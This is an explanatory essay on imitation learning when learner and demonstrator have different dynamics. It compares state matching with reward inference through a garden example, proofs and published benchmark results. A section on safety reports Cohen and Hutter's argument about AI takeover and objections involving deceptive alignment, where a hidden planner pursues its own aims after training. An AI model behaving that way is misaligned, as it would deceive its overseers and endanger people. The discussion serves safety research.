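# Whether copying a demonstrator's states captures what they wanted when the learner can act differently

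## The problem: one demonstration, two ways to learn from it

In imitation learning, a machine learning system, called the learner, picks up a skill from examples of a demonstrator performing it. The demonstrator can be a person, a robot or another program. Engineers use this method when showing a behaviour is easier than writing a formula that scores it, as with driving, walking or handling objects.

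Demonstrator and learner often differ in body or abilities. A four-legged robot with a gripper cannot follow every motion of a human hand, and a car with a different gearbox responds differently to the same pedal. *Demo-JEPA* (2026), which concerns robots that learn a task from one demonstration by another body, calls this "embodiment gap" a central bottleneck of robotic imitation learning.

A learner in this position can use state matching, which means trying to pass through the same situations as the demonstrator with whatever actions its own body needs. Or it can use reward inference, which means working out what the demonstrator was after and finding its own way there. *Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025), a survey of the field, describes a similar contrast between methods for learning how an expert solves a task and methods for learning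 why the expert behaves that way. The choice matters little when the learner and demonstrator have the same body, but it can determine where the learner goes when their bodies differ.

### A garden with a gate

In a garden laid out as a grid, a demonstrator walks from cell S to cell G, three cells to the right in the bottom row. The two cells between them hold a gate and, behind it, a flower bed. A hedge fills the space above those two cells. The demonstrator goes around the hedge in nine steps, three up, three across and three down. The learner could follow the same nine steps, or it could go through the gate and over the flower bed and arrive in three.

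The recording shows the same ten cells whatever the demonstrator's reason for taking the long way. They may have been unable to unlock the gate. They may have had the key but wanted to spare the bed. Or the walk itself may have mattered to them, say because they wanted to inspect the hedge.

Researchers describe such problems as Markov decision processes, and *Learning from Observation* (Burnwal, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) gives the standard definitions. A state describes the situation at one moment; in the garden, it is the cell where the walker stands. An action is what the walker does there, such as a step to the right. The dynamics, written P(s′ | s, a), give the probability that the next state is s′ after action a in state s. They depend on the walker's body, or on whether the walker has the key. A step to the right from S takes the learner into the gateway, but if the gate was locked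 to the demonstrator, the same step would have left them at S. A policy π is a rule for choosing an action in each state, or for how likely each action is.

A reward function r assigns each state a number measuring how good it is to be there, though some versions score pairs of state and action instead. The return of a policy is the expected sum of the rewards it collects, with a reward t steps ahead multiplied by γ^t. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1, so later rewards count for less. If arriving at G earns a reward of 1, every other reward is 0, and γ is 0.9, then the three-step shortcut has a return of 0.9³, or about 0.73, and the nine-step route has a return of 0.9⁹, or about 0.39. The shortcut is much better under this reward, but it may not be under one that also penalizes trampling flowers.

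One more quantity is needed, because both approaches use it. State occupancy is the share of discounted time that a policy spends in each state:

ρ_π(s) = (1 − γ) · Σ_t γ^t · P(s_t = s | π)

The factor (1 − γ) makes the shares add up to one. The return follows from the occupancy by simple weighting:

return of π = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s ρ_π(s) · r(s)

The formula for occupancy contains no reward, so an observer can estimate occupancy from recordings without knowing what the demonstrator wanted. Two policies with equal occupancies have equal returns under every reward that depends only on states.

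### Why copying actions fails

The most direct method is behavioural cloning, which trains a policy to predict the demonstrator's action from each recorded state. This works only to the extent that an action has the same effect for the learner as it had for the demonstrator.

In *State-only Imitation with Transition Dynamics Mismatch*, Gangwani and Peng (2020) took a policy that a simulated four-legged robot used to walk under normal gravity and ran it with gravity halved. The policy transferred poorly. They explain that when two agents have different dynamics, the same action from the same state leads them to different next states, so the demonstrator's recorded actions are of little use to the learner.

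Copying actions goes worse in some cases than in others. In *State Alignment-based Imitation Learning*, Liu, Ling and colleagues (2019) tried cloning on six altered bodies, simulated "ants" and "swimmers" with changed weights or limb lengths. The heavy ant and the ant with altered legs failed to move about because the copied actions led them into dangerous states. The other four bodies moved less efficiently but still scored reasonably well. A copied action may therefore still work when the dynamics differ, but there is no assurance that it will. Such differences are common. Burnwal and colleagues point out that even two robots of the same make can differ because of a mechanical fault, a low battery, a slippery floor or a heavier load.

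Liu and colleagues also describe a slow robot that learns to cross a maze from a fast one. The slow robot cannot execute the fast robot's actions, but the same path is equally good for both. This suggests copying the states and ignoring the actions. *Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation* (Torabi, Warnell and Stone, 2018) defines the aim of such learning as having the same effect on the environment, even if the actions differ.

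### The demonstration as a target, or as evidence

State matching turns this idea into an optimisation problem:

choose π to minimise D(ρ_learner, ρ_demonstrator)

Here ρ_learner is the occupancy of π under the learner's own dynamics, and D measures how far apart two distributions are. A simple choice is the total variation distance, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities for each state. It is 0 when the distributions are identical and 1 when they have no state in common.

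In the garden, give every visited cell equal weight. The detour covers ten cells, so each gets 1/10. The shortcut covers four, so each gets 1/4. The routes share only S and G. The distance is then

½ × (2 × |1/4 − 1/10| + 2 × 1/4 + 8 × 1/10) = ½ × (0.3 + 0.5 + 0.8) = 0.8

The distance depends on the weighting. With γ at 0.9 and a walker who stays at G after arriving, it drops to about 0.51, because much of the discounted time on either route is spent at G. The ranking stays the same, since the learner can walk the detour, and the detour's distance from itself is 0. The formula doesn't include the demonstrator's reason for taking the detour, so exact state matching picks the detour whether the gate was locked, the bed was precious or the walk was worth taking.

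State occupancy also doesn't capture the order in which states are visited. In an example from Burnwal and colleagues, a demonstrator goes round a circle clockwise and a learner goes round it counterclockwise. They spend the same time in every state but behave differently. Many methods therefore compare transitions, which are pairs of consecutive states, and others try to follow the sequence of states. All of these are forms of state matching.

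Reward inference has two steps:

1. find a reward r that explains ρ_demonstrator, meaning that the demonstrator's behaviour is best, or nearly best, for r under the demonstrator's dynamics;
2. choose π to maximise the return of r under the learner's dynamics.

Step 1 is called inverse reinforcement learning, since step 2 is ordinary reinforcement learning. Step 1 never has a unique answer. A reward of zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour, because it makes every policy equally good, so practical methods add assumptions to choose among the candidate rewards.

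State matching treats the demonstrated occupancy as a target and counts any departure from it as error, whereas reward inference uses it as evidence about the reward r. Once the learner has estimated r, it no longer needs the demonstrated route and will leave it wherever another route yields more estimated reward under the learner's own dynamics.

### With the same dynamics, the two largely coincide

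The two methods produce nearly the same policy in the ordinary case, where demonstrator and learner share the same dynamics. Ho and Ermon (2016) proved this in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* by working out which policy results when a learner first infers a reward and then optimises it.

Their version of reward inference models the demonstrator as someone who pursues a high return but otherwise acts as randomly as possible. The causal entropy H(π) measures that randomness. Ho and Ermon write in terms of costs; in terms of rewards, the inference step looks for the r that maximises

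(demonstrator's return on r) − max over π of [return of π on r + H(π)] − ψ(r)

The first two terms favour an r that gives the demonstrator a high return and other policies a low one. The last term, ψ, is a penalty that keeps r from overfitting a small sample. The planning step then uses this r to find the policy with the highest return plus entropy.

It helps to think of r as a set of prices. Suppose the current candidate policy spends more time in some state than the demonstrator did. Lowering r there costs the candidate more than it costs the demonstrator, so the inference step lowers it. Where the candidate spends too little time, the inference step raises r. The planner responds to the new prices, and the process settles when no adjustment helps. With no penalty on r, that happens only when the learner's occupancy equals the demonstrator's exactly. With a penalty, inference followed by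 planning yields the same policy as the single problem

minimise D(ρ_learner, ρ_demonstrator) − H(π)

where the choice of ψ determines which measure D appears. In the language of optimisation, matching occupancies is the primal problem, and the inferred reward is the list of dual variables, one for each constraint that the two occupancies agree.

Ho and Ermon concluded from this that if the goal is to imitate, the learner can match occupancies directly without first inferring the reward, which saves a great deal of computation. They built an algorithm that does this, and many later algorithms are based on it. *Matching Multiple Experts* (2026) still states the equivalence in this form, with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, another measure of difference between distributions, in place of D.

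The occupancies in Ho and Ermon's proof count pairs of state and action. Torabi and colleagues proved a counterpart for transitions, with the entropy term left out. They showed that inferring a reward over transitions and then optimising it gives the same transition occupancy as matching transitions directly. The policies may differ, since different actions can have the same effect. In *Imitation Learning from Observations by Minimizing Inverse Dynamics Disagreement*, Yang, Ma and colleagues (2019) compared the objectives for matching state-action pairs and matching transitions. When the demonstrator and learner share the same dynamics, the gap between these objectives equals the extent to which the two agents use different actions for the same transition. If only one action leads from a given state to the next, the gap is zero. The garden is such a case, since only a step to the right leads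 from S into the gateway.

The two approaches coincide only partly. If the designer allows only a narrow family of rewards, such as weighted sums of a few hand-picked features, the learner matches the demonstrator in those features alone and may differ in other ways. The theorem also concerns only the policy and does not establish that the inferred r is the demonstrator's actual reward. As long as the learner and demonstrator share the same dynamics, nobody needs to know whether it is.

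### What changes when the learner has other options

The proof relies on the fact that the demonstrator's policy is one the learner could adopt, with the same consequences. That is trivially true when both live under the same P. To see what happens otherwise, it helps to ask which occupancies an agent can achieve at all. The time it spends in a state has to come from somewhere: either it starts there or it arrives from another state. For every state s,

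Σ_a ρ(s, a) = (1 − γ) · p₀(s) + γ · Σ_{s′, a′} P(s | s′, a′) · ρ(s′, a′)

where p₀ is the distribution of starting states and ρ(s, a) the discounted share of time spent taking action a in s. Every non-negative ρ that satisfies these equations is achievable, and nothing else is. The dynamics P appear on the right-hand side. A learner with different dynamics therefore has a different set of achievable occupancies, and the demonstrator's occupancy may or may not belong to it.

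Sometimes the learner cannot match the demonstrator's occupancy. *Imitation Learning from Observations under Transition Model Disparity* (Gangwani, Zhou and Peng, 2022) describes a demonstrator who crosses a grid along the diagonal and a learner that can move only horizontally and vertically. The learner can visit every cell the demonstrator visited, but it has to pass through neighbouring cells on the way and cannot reproduce any of the demonstrator's steps in a single move. On a four-by-four grid, the diagonal has four cells and the learner's staircase path has seven. If the cells on each path are weighted equally, the total variation distance between the two state distributions is 3/7, or about 0.43. *Robust Inverse Reinforcement Learning under Transition Dynamics Mismatch* (Viano, Huang and colleagues, 2020) expresses the general condition for a match as a system of linear equations in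 the learner's action probabilities. If the system has no solution, no learner policy can produce the demonstrator's occupancy.

Trying to match an unreachable target can make a learner fail the task outright. In *Experience-Based Feasibility-Aware Generative Adversarial Imitation from Observation under Embodiment Mismatch*, Takebayashi, Perantoni and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated point with a speed limit to reach a goal eight metres away. The demonstrations all followed the same path, but half moved faster than the point could, and a run ended as soon as the point broke its limit. When trained simply to match the demonstrated transitions, the point reached the goal in 15 percent of trials. It succeeded in 90 percent when training gave less weight to demonstrated steps unlike any it had managed itself. In a second set-up, where the point could follow only two of the five demonstrated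 paths, it succeeded in 50 percent of trials with plain matching and 100 percent when such steps counted for less.

The garden shows the opposite change. The learner can do everything the demonstrator did, and if the gate was locked to the demonstrator, the learner can also do more, so the set of achievable occupancies is larger. This does not change the result of state matching, because a distance of 0 was already achievable and still is. Reward inference maximises r over the whole set, so its result can move to one of the new occupancies.

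This holds only if the inference step uses the demonstrator's dynamics. The learner that Viano and colleagues analyse doesn't know those dynamics, so it fits a reward using its own, under the constraint that its occupancy equal the demonstrator's. Because of that constraint, the result is state matching again, although the method is called inverse reinforcement learning. In the garden, such a learner in effect assumes that the demonstrator could have used the gate. It infers a reward that favours the detour over an open shortcut, and takes the detour. This is right if the demonstrator had the key, but if the demonstrator was locked out, the learner has wrongly inferred a preference from a detour the demonstrator had to take.

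### What the demonstrator wanted

Judging between the two approaches requires a standard independent of both. One such standard is the demonstrator's intent, meaning what they would want this learner to do given its abilities. Intent is usually modeled as the policy that earns the highest return on the demonstrator's true reward under the learner's dynamics. If the gate was locked and the demonstrator only wanted to get to G, the intended path is the shortcut. If they wanted the bed spared, the true reward includes a penalty for crossing the bed, and the intended path is the detour as long as the penalty outweighs six extra steps. If the walk itself mattered, the reward is earned along the route, and the intended path is again the detour. Exact state matching is right in two of these three cases, but its probability of being right need not be two in three because the cases may not be equally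 likely.

People dispute whether a demonstrator's intent covers only the result or also how the demonstrator achieved it. In *The question of ‘what to imitate’* (2007), the psychologists Carpenter and Call imagine a robot learning from an actor who pushes a lever with his foot. If his arms are usable, it might be appropriate for the robot to use its foot too. If they are broken, the visible act is the same, but the robot might do better to use its hands, because it doesn't share his constraint.

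Alissandrakis, Nehaniv and Dautenhahn (2002), in *Imitation With ALICE*, made the choice explicit in a small simulation. They treated chess pieces as agents with different bodies and had one piece imitate another's walk across the board. The imitator could aim at the final square alone, at each square where the demonstrator's moves ended, or at every square along the way. In the garden, the first setting requires only reaching G, so it permits the shortcut. The other two also require reaching at least the two far corners of the detour, which rules the shortcut out. The same paper describes a robot that learns to paint walls. It could repeat the worker's brush strokes one by one, or throw a bucket of paint at the wall, provided the wall ended up evenly covered and the carpet clean. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis accept that the precise trajectory matters in some tasks and that a different path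 to a similar result is entirely valid in others.

Even if the demonstrator cared about the manner in which the task was done, the learner need not copy their actions. Viano and colleagues use only rewards over states because how good an action is depends on the dynamics, so there is no reason to expect a preference for a particular action to carry over to a learner with a different body. The aspects of manner that can carry over are those that show up in states, such as where the agent passes, how close it comes to things and what it leaves undisturbed.

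The usual model of intent can also differ from what the demonstrator wants. Suppose the demonstrator went around the hedge because they enjoy the walk. Their true reward favours the long route, so the model sends the learner that way too. But most people who enjoy a walk would presumably be content for a robot on an errand to use the gate. If they had gone around to inspect the hedge, they would want the robot to pass it too. A reward over cells is the same in both cases, and to distinguish them it would have to depend on who is walking.

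## The case for following the demonstrated states

The main argument for state matching is that it works without knowing why the demonstrator acted as they did. Recordings alone don't tell the learner whether the gate was locked, whether the bed mattered or whether the walk was the point. But if the learner reproduces the demonstrator's state occupancy, it gets the same reward as the demonstrator under every reward function that depends only on states, including the true one if it is of this kind.

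### What a near match costs

A trained policy rarely matches an occupancy exactly, so the argument needs a limit on the cost of a near match. Suppose the total variation distance between the two occupancies is d, and every state's reward lies between −Rmax and Rmax. The return is the sum of rewards weighted by occupancy, divided by (1 − γ), so

demonstrator's return − learner's return = 1/(1 − γ) · Σ_s [ρ_demonstrator(s) − ρ_learner(s)] · r(s)

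No term in the sum can exceed Rmax times the absolute difference between the two occupancies in that state. Those absolute differences add up to 2d, since the total variation distance is half their sum. The returns therefore differ by at most

2 · d · Rmax / (1 − γ)

*On Value Discrepancy of Imitation Learning* (2019) and *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments* (2020) give bounds of this type for state-action pairs. The derivation above does not use the dynamics, so for rewards that depend only on states, it also holds when the learner's body differs from the demonstrator's. No policy can have a return above Rmax / (1 − γ), so the learner loses at most 2d times the largest possible return. If d is 0.05, the loss is at most 10 percent of that return.

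No tighter bound holds without further assumptions about the reward. If the reward is Rmax in every state where the demonstrator spends more time than the learner, and −Rmax in every state where the learner spends more, the learner falls short by exactly 2 · d · Rmax / (1 − γ). So any policy with a different occupancy does worse than the demonstrator under some reward, and minimizing d minimizes the learner's worst possible shortfall. In the garden, with γ at 0.9, the shortcut's distance of 0.51 allows a shortfall of about 10 · Rmax, roughly the best possible return, while the detour allows no shortfall.

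The worst case, though, includes a penalty for standing at G, because a learner that takes the shortcut gets there sooner and stays longer. Hardly anyone who walks to G would have that preference, and a learner that ruled it out could justify more shortcuts. But ruling it out means guessing about the reward, which state matching does not require.

The bound also applies in the other direction, so a learner that closely matches the demonstrator can't do much better than the demonstrator. Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis treat this as part of the design of imitation learning, whose agents are not generally meant to outperform the expert. In *Value from Observations* (2025), agents trained on recordings of states without rewards are likewise not expected to exceed the demonstrator. This limit seems acceptable when the demonstrator is already competent and a mistake about their purpose would have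 serious consequences.

### Rewards and states outside the guarantee

If the demonstrator also cared about effort or force, equal state occupancy isn't enough. A heavy robot arm can follow the same positions as a light one and use far more energy. A strong gripper can carry a glass along the demonstrated path while squeezing it much harder than a hand would, and a recording of positions won't show the difference.

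Matching states can also miss differences in speed. Liu and colleagues imagine a demonstrator who completes 100 rounds of a cyclic movement while the learner completes 10. Both spread their time over the cycle in roughly the same way, so their state distributions nearly match. Matching transitions would reveal the difference, because the demonstrator moves farther between consecutive recorded states. The derivation above also applies to rewards over transitions if d is the distance between transition occupancies.

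An engineer can also add speed, force or energy use to the state. This extends the guarantee but makes the target harder to reach. A heavy robot may be able to match a light one's positions, but not while using the same amount of energy.

Other omissions are harder to foresee. In the garden, a learner wider than the demonstrator could visit the same ten cells in the same order but scrape the hedge all the way round. If the recordings contain only cells, the distance is 0 despite the damage.

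When the learner can't match the occupancy, the bound still holds but may be too loose to help. In the earlier four-by-four grid example, the demonstrator crosses diagonally and the learner has to take a staircase path. If all cells on a path count equally, d is 3/7, and the bound allows the learner's average reward per cell to fall below the demonstrator's by up to 6/7 of Rmax. That looks too pessimistic, since the staircase is never more than one cell from the diagonal.

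The Wasserstein distance takes this into account by measuring how far, on average, the weight of one distribution must move to turn it into the other. Here 3/7 of the weight must move one cell, so the distance is 3/7 of a cell. If the reward changes by at most L between neighbouring cells, the average reward falls short by at most 3/7 · L. When L is a tenth of Rmax, that is about 4 percent of Rmax, compared with 86 percent before. Gangwani and Peng prove an inequality of this kind for any sufficiently smooth function of states and actions. But smoothness is an assumption about the reward, and a flower bed beside a path violates it, because one step to the side changes the reward a lot.

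### Predicting the next state and finding an action for it

Liu and colleagues built a state-matching method for learners with different dynamics and called it SAIL, for state alignment-based imitation learning. It has five steps:

1. Train a network on the recordings to predict, from the current state, where the demonstrator would go next.
2. Let the learner move at random, and use its experience to train an inverse dynamics model. Given two consecutive states, this model estimates which of the learner's actions leads from one to the other.
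3. Feed the predicted next state into the inverse dynamics model to get a suggested action for any state.
4. Reward the learner for visiting the states that the demonstrator visited.
5. Train the learner on this reward by reinforcement learning, with a penalty for straying from the suggested actions.

The predictor is a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short, noisy code and builds its output from that code. The noise makes the network's predictions for neighbouring states almost the same, so a learner that has drifted slightly off the path still gets a target on the path, and the suggested action leads it back. On an ant with twice the usual density, SAIL scored up to 5,208 with this predictor and −62 with an ordinary network.

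The reward in step 4 comes from a second definition of the Wasserstein distance: the largest gap that any smooth function φ can open between its average over the demonstrated states and its average over the learner's states. SAIL trains a network to approximate this φ. In a run of T steps, a move to state s′ then earns

(1/T) · [φ(s′) − average of φ over the demonstrated states]

Over a run, these rewards sum to the negative of the Wasserstein distance. In effect, φ is the smooth reward function on which the learner currently falls furthest short of the demonstrator, and training raises the learner's score on it.

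SAIL needs both the state reward and the suggested actions. The state reward alone can't distinguish 10 rounds of a cycle from 100. The predictor behind the suggested actions is trained only on demonstrated states and becomes unreliable when the learner is far from them. In tests on a simulated cheetah and a simulated humanoid, the combination did best and the state reward alone did worst.

Liu and colleagues tested SAIL on their six altered ants and swimmers, using recordings of the standard bodies as demonstrations. They compared it with behavioural cloning, GAIL and AIRL. GAIL, Ho and Ermon's algorithm, matches state-action pairs, and AIRL (adversarial inverse reinforcement learning) infers a reward. The scores below are averages over 20 runs, and higher is better.

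| Learner's body | SAIL | Behavioural cloning | AIRL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant with shortened front legs ("disabled") | 3,306 | 1,042 | −3,253 | −1,034 |
| Heavy ant | 5,608 | 551 | −62 | −1,089 |
| Light ant | 4,335 | 4,937 | −626 | −972 |
| Swimmer with altered segments | 288 | 249 | 283 | 228 |
| Light swimmer | 343 | 278 | 68 | −4 |
| Heavy swimmer | 286 | 256 | 301 | 255 |

SAIL performed best on four of the six bodies, by a wide margin on the disabled and heavy ants. Behavioral cloning did best on the light ant, and AIRL did best on the heavy swimmer.

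AIRL's −3,253 is not evidence against reward inference, because AIRL failed at the hopper and ant tasks even with unaltered bodies. It scored only 3 or 4 on the simulated hopping robot, where the demonstrator scored 3,566, and below −380 on the ant, where the demonstrator scored 6,191. On the unaltered swimmer it equalled the demonstrator, and it also did well with two of the three altered swimmer bodies. These results date from 2019 and probably reflect how well one implementation trained within a million steps. The comparison with cloning is more informative, since cloning did well on the unaltered ant when it had enough demonstrations.

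Liu and colleagues also offer a theoretical reason to follow states. A demonstrator might jump back and forth between states A and B when it could also stay in either. AIRL scores a move as the sum of one number for the state it leaves and one for the state it enters. For the jump from A to B to beat staying in A, entering B must be worth more than entering A, and the jump back requires the opposite. No reward of this form satisfies both, whereas SAIL only has to predict B after A and A after B. Walking and running are similarly cyclic. Still, a reward that scored each pair of states separately could easily explain the jumping, so the example counts only against rewards of AIRL's form, not against reward inference in general.

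### Aiming at states within reach

SAIL's predictor outputs the state the demonstrator would reach next, but a learner with a different body may have no action that leads there. Gangwani and Peng instead have the learner imitate its own best attempts, which it keeps in a buffer of five runs. A network trained like SAIL's φ scores each new run by how closely its states resemble the demonstrated ones, and a run that scores higher than the worst one in the buffer replaces it. Since the learner produced these runs itself, they are physically possible for it, and it knows which actions it took. The buffer serves as a proxy for the demonstrator, and its runs resemble the demonstrations more closely as the learner improves.

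Gangwani and Peng gave their learners a single demonstration of 1,000 states. When they doubled the density of a simulated cheetah, the score fell from 5,974 to 923 for a learner that matched the demonstrated states directly, and from 5,240 to 3,975 for one that used a proxy. When they tripled the joint friction of the hopping robot, the score fell from 2,130 to 810 with direct matching and from 2,751 to 2,084 with the proxy. Direct matching scored higher on the unchanged cheetah, so the proxy helped on that task only when the dynamics differed.

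Their learner, which imitates its buffer with AIRL, scored 2,751 on the unchanged hopping robot, whereas AIRL scored 3 or 4 on the hopping robot in Liu and colleagues' tests. The set-ups differ, but the gap is a further reason not to rely on AIRL's results in the SAIL comparison.

Gangwani and colleagues (2022) train a separate policy called the advisor. At each demonstrated state, the advisor tries to pick the action that brings the learner nearest to the demonstrator's next state. A network trained on the demonstrated transitions measures nearness, scoring similar transitions close to 1 and others lower. On the grid, the advisor picks a horizontal or vertical step to a cell beside the next one on the diagonal. The learner imitates the advisor's choices and also learns to return when it leaves the demonstrated states. The advisor can't replace the learner because it considers only one step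 at a time. With a simulated walker of double mass, the advisor alone earned 7 percent of the demonstrator's return, while the learner it guided earned 50 percent.

In many of the tests, this learner beat a method that matches demonstrated transitions directly. Neither it nor the alternatives made much progress with an ant under halved gravity or a humanoid of double mass. A method that matched states instead of transitions was a strong competitor in several tasks. Part of the difficulty may therefore come from requiring the learner to make the same transitions, when it could visit the same states through different ones.

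The proxy and the advisor each stand in for the demonstrator, which changes what the equal-return guarantee covers. The learner's distance from the demonstrator is at most its distance from the stand-in plus the stand-in's distance from the demonstrator. Training can reduce the learner's distance from the stand-in to nearly zero, but the learner's body limits how close any stand-in can be to the demonstrator.

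### Leaving out what the learner cannot do

If a dataset contains many demonstrations, the learner can concentrate on those it can follow. Cao and Sadigh (2021), in *Learning from Imperfect Demonstrations from Agents with Varying Dynamics*, calculate a feasibility score for each demonstration. They train an inverse dynamics model on the learner's random movements, place a simulated learner at the start of the demonstration and have it try to follow. The score is 1 if the learner stays close to the demonstrated path and falls gradually to 0 as its average distance from the path grows. They multiply this by an optimality score, which compares the demonstration's return with the best return from a similar starting point. The product determines how often training uses the demonstration.

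One experiment tested the weighted learner on a robot arm that had to lower an object onto a table without hitting an obstacle. The learner's arm had three working joints and only two possible routes, while some demonstrations came from an arm with seven working joints, which could take many routes. Of the 1,000 demonstrations, 1 percent were good ones from a three-joint arm, and the rest were split equally between poor ones from that arm and good ones from the seven-joint arm. The weighted learner outperformed SAIL and the other methods by a large margin, both in simulation and on a real arm.

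This is not quite a test of state matching alone, because the optimality score requires every demonstration's return, which SAIL never receives. Cao and Sadigh found that feasibility scores did worse without optimality scores. Their method also requires a simulator in which the learner can attempt each demonstration.

Takebayashi and colleagues do without both requirements. As the robot practises, a network learns to reconstruct the transitions the robot has made. It reconstructs unfamiliar transitions badly, so a large error on a demonstrated transition suggests that the robot can't perform it, and the transition gets a low weight. At first the robot has done very little, so nearly everything looks infeasible. In the test with a speed-limited point, the average weight of the feasible demonstrations rose from 0.14 after 100 rounds of training to 0.92 after 3,000, while that of the infeasible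 ones rose only from 0.02 to 0.14.

In a more realistic test from the same paper, people used a handheld device to record 30 demonstrations of reaching for an object and picking it up, including some fast and steeply tilted movements that a four-legged robot would struggle to copy. In simulation, with the object at random positions, the weighted learner succeeded in 86 percent of trials and plain transition matching in 35 percent. On the real robot, the weighted learner picked up the object in 30 of 40 attempts, against 6 of 40 for plain matching. However, the weights reflect only what the robot's body can do, not terrain or obstacles.

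Weighting works best when some demonstrations avoid the stretches that the learner can't reproduce. If every demonstration includes the same infeasible stretch, giving it a low weight leaves the learner without guidance there. With weighting, the equal-return guarantee applies to the demonstrations kept in training, which may not represent the demonstrator's behaviour as a whole.

### Measuring nearness over longer stretches

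Most of these methods compare single states or single transitions, but two states with similar coordinates can belong to very different behaviours. Qu, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Imitation from Observations with Trajectory-Level Generative Embeddings*, compare stretches of 32 steps. They train a diffusion model, a network that learns to remove added noise, on a large set of recorded runs of mixed quality. The model's internal representation gives each stretch a position in an abstract space. A state gets more reward when its stretch lies closer to stretches from a single demonstration. The logarithm in their formula makes the reward fall gradually with distance, so even behaviour far from the demonstration gets some indication of how to improve.

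In two of their tests, the demonstrator and the learner had different bodies. The demonstrator was a simulated cheetah with half the usual torso in one test and an ant with two disabled legs in the other, while the learner's data came from the standard bodies. Their method came close to the demonstrator's performance in both tests. SMODICE, which reweights recorded data to match the demonstrator's occupancy, levelled off well below that on the cheetah, and a related method, DILO, failed on both. Success therefore meant that a learner with a sound body matched an impaired demonstrator. The tests didn't measure how much more the sound body could have achieved.

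The learned measure can also mislead. On one set of door-opening data where the demonstrator and learner had the same body, the method scored 11, while DILO scored 101. Qu and colleagues suggest that a stretch may look more like a failed attempt at the same phase of the task than like a successful stretch from another phase.

### Staying within what people do

A separate argument for imitation concerns safety. *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (Cohen and Hutter, 2025, *AI Magazine*) argues that an advanced AI system trained to imitate people would probably not take control of humanity and let it die out. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few who did would accept human extinction. Such behavior would therefore be a very poor imitation of any person and easy to tell apart from human behavior, but an advanced imitation learner will probably imitate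 well.

Cohen and Hutter also answer six objections, most of which involve part of the system taking control of its behaviour to pursue its own goals. One objection, from David Krueger, is relevant here. "Achieve this goal optimally" may be a simpler description of some recorded behaviour than "achieve it as a human would", so a learner biased towards simple explanations might switch from copying people to optimising. Cohen and Hutter reply that the learner's explanation has to fit all of its data, and that human effort looks nothing like optimal planning. For example, people may spend hours on the wording of a paper, but they don't seize the world's resources to perfect it.

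Another objection, from Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that a system able to simulate human planning must contain a planner. They answer that such a planner only outputs a plan, and nobody has shown that any part of the system would carry it out. A further worry is deceptive alignment, in which a hidden planner imitates people during training and pursues its own aims afterwards. One of their replies to this depends on the network's design, and they acknowledge that it isn't conclusive.

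Cohen and Hutter contrast imitation learners with systems that plan over the long term and are "trained to be as competent as possible, not as human-like as possible", which they consider dangerous. Reward inference ends with this kind of planning, so on their view it would presumably need more caution the more capable the learner is.

In *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, Cohen and Hutter (2021) study a learner that deliberately underestimates the probability of each action the demonstrator might take and uses the leftover probability to ask the demonstrator what to do. They prove that if an event would have been unlikely with the demonstrator acting throughout, its probability can be bounded above when the learner acts instead. The learner's requests for help also quickly become rare.

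Both arguments are about copying decisions. The 2025 paper describes learned imitation as predicting what actions a human would take, and the 2021 proof assumes that learner and demonstrator act in the same environment. When the learner has a different body, a human's decisions may not have the same consequences, as the cloned ants showed. State matching preserves part of the argument because it compares consequences directly. The learner's share of discounted time in any set of states exceeds the demonstrator's by at most d. If the demonstrator never entered the flower bed, the learner can spend at most a share d of its discounted time there.

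This gives more protection against harms that last longer. Suppose γ is 0.99 and d is 0.01. A permanent harm that begins by step 100 takes up at least 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 percent, of discounted time, so the learner can cause one that early in at most about 3 percent of runs. A single step onto the flower bed takes up at most 1 percent of discounted time, so the learner could step on it once in every run and stay within the same d.

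Matching states can also discourage a harm only if the recorded states would show it, and it constrains the learner's means only indirectly. A system that copies human decisions uses human means, but a state-matching learner finds its own actions by optimisation and may use a grip no person would use, as long as the recorded states match the demonstrator's. It resembles the planners that Cohen and Hutter warn about in this respect, although its objective is more modest because no outcome can score higher than a perfect match with the demonstrator's states.

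## The case for inferring the reward and planning afresh

A learner that matches the demonstrator's states can at best do about as well as the demonstrator, while one that infers the reward can do better by using abilities the demonstrator lacked. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell made the classic statement of this view in a 2000 paper on inverse reinforcement learning. *EvIL* (Sapora, Swamy and colleagues, 2024) quotes them as saying that reinforcement learning is based on the assumption that a reward defines a task better than a policy does, because it is more "succinct, robust, and transferable".

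Sapora and colleagues illustrate succinctness with a road map. Suppose it has 1,000 junctions, each with four roads leading out. A table of how likely drivers are to take each road has 4,000 entries and works for only one destination. Covering every destination would take four million entries. A reward that records how much drivers like or dislike each road also has 4,000 entries, but a route planner can use it for any destination. They note that Google Maps relies on this kind of reward inference.

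### One reward, several routes

The road map changes the destination and leaves the driver's abilities alone. In the garden, the abilities change. Keep the earlier values, with a reward of 1 for arriving at G and γ at 0.9, and suppose that entering the flower bed costs c. The learner would enter the bed on the second step of the shortcut, so

return of the shortcut = 0.9³ − 0.9² · c ≈ 0.73 − 0.81 · c

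return of the detour = 0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

If the gate was just locked to the demonstrator and nobody cares about the bed, c is 0 and the learner takes the shortcut. If c is above 0.42, it takes the detour. Given the correct reward, the same planner chooses correctly in both cases, while a fixed route is right in only one.

The reward also applies to situations nobody demonstrated. Suppose a gardener cuts a passage through the hedge one row above the bed. The learner can now reach G in five steps without touching the flowers, for a return of 0.9⁵, or 0.59. With c at 0.5, this beats both the shortcut (0.32) and the detour (0.39). A state-matching learner would still take the long way. If a fallen branch blocked that route, the learner would stay as close as possible to the demonstrated cells, whether or not that brought it to G.

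### How behaviour becomes evidence about the reward

All of this takes the correct reward as given, and the learner has to get it from recordings. The usual method, which Brian Ziebart developed, is maximum causal entropy inference. It rests on the model of a purposeful but partly random demonstrator that Ho and Ermon used in their proof, in which costly mistakes are rarer than cheap ones. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017), in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, build on this model. Its equations are

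Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ · average of V(s′) over the possible next states

V(s) = log Σ_a exp Q(s, a)

π(a | s) = exp[Q(s, a) − V(s)]

Q is the value of taking action a now and continuing in the same noisy way, and V is a softened maximum of Q over the actions. "Causal" means that the demonstrator chooses each action knowing only what has happened so far, and can't choose how chance events turn out.

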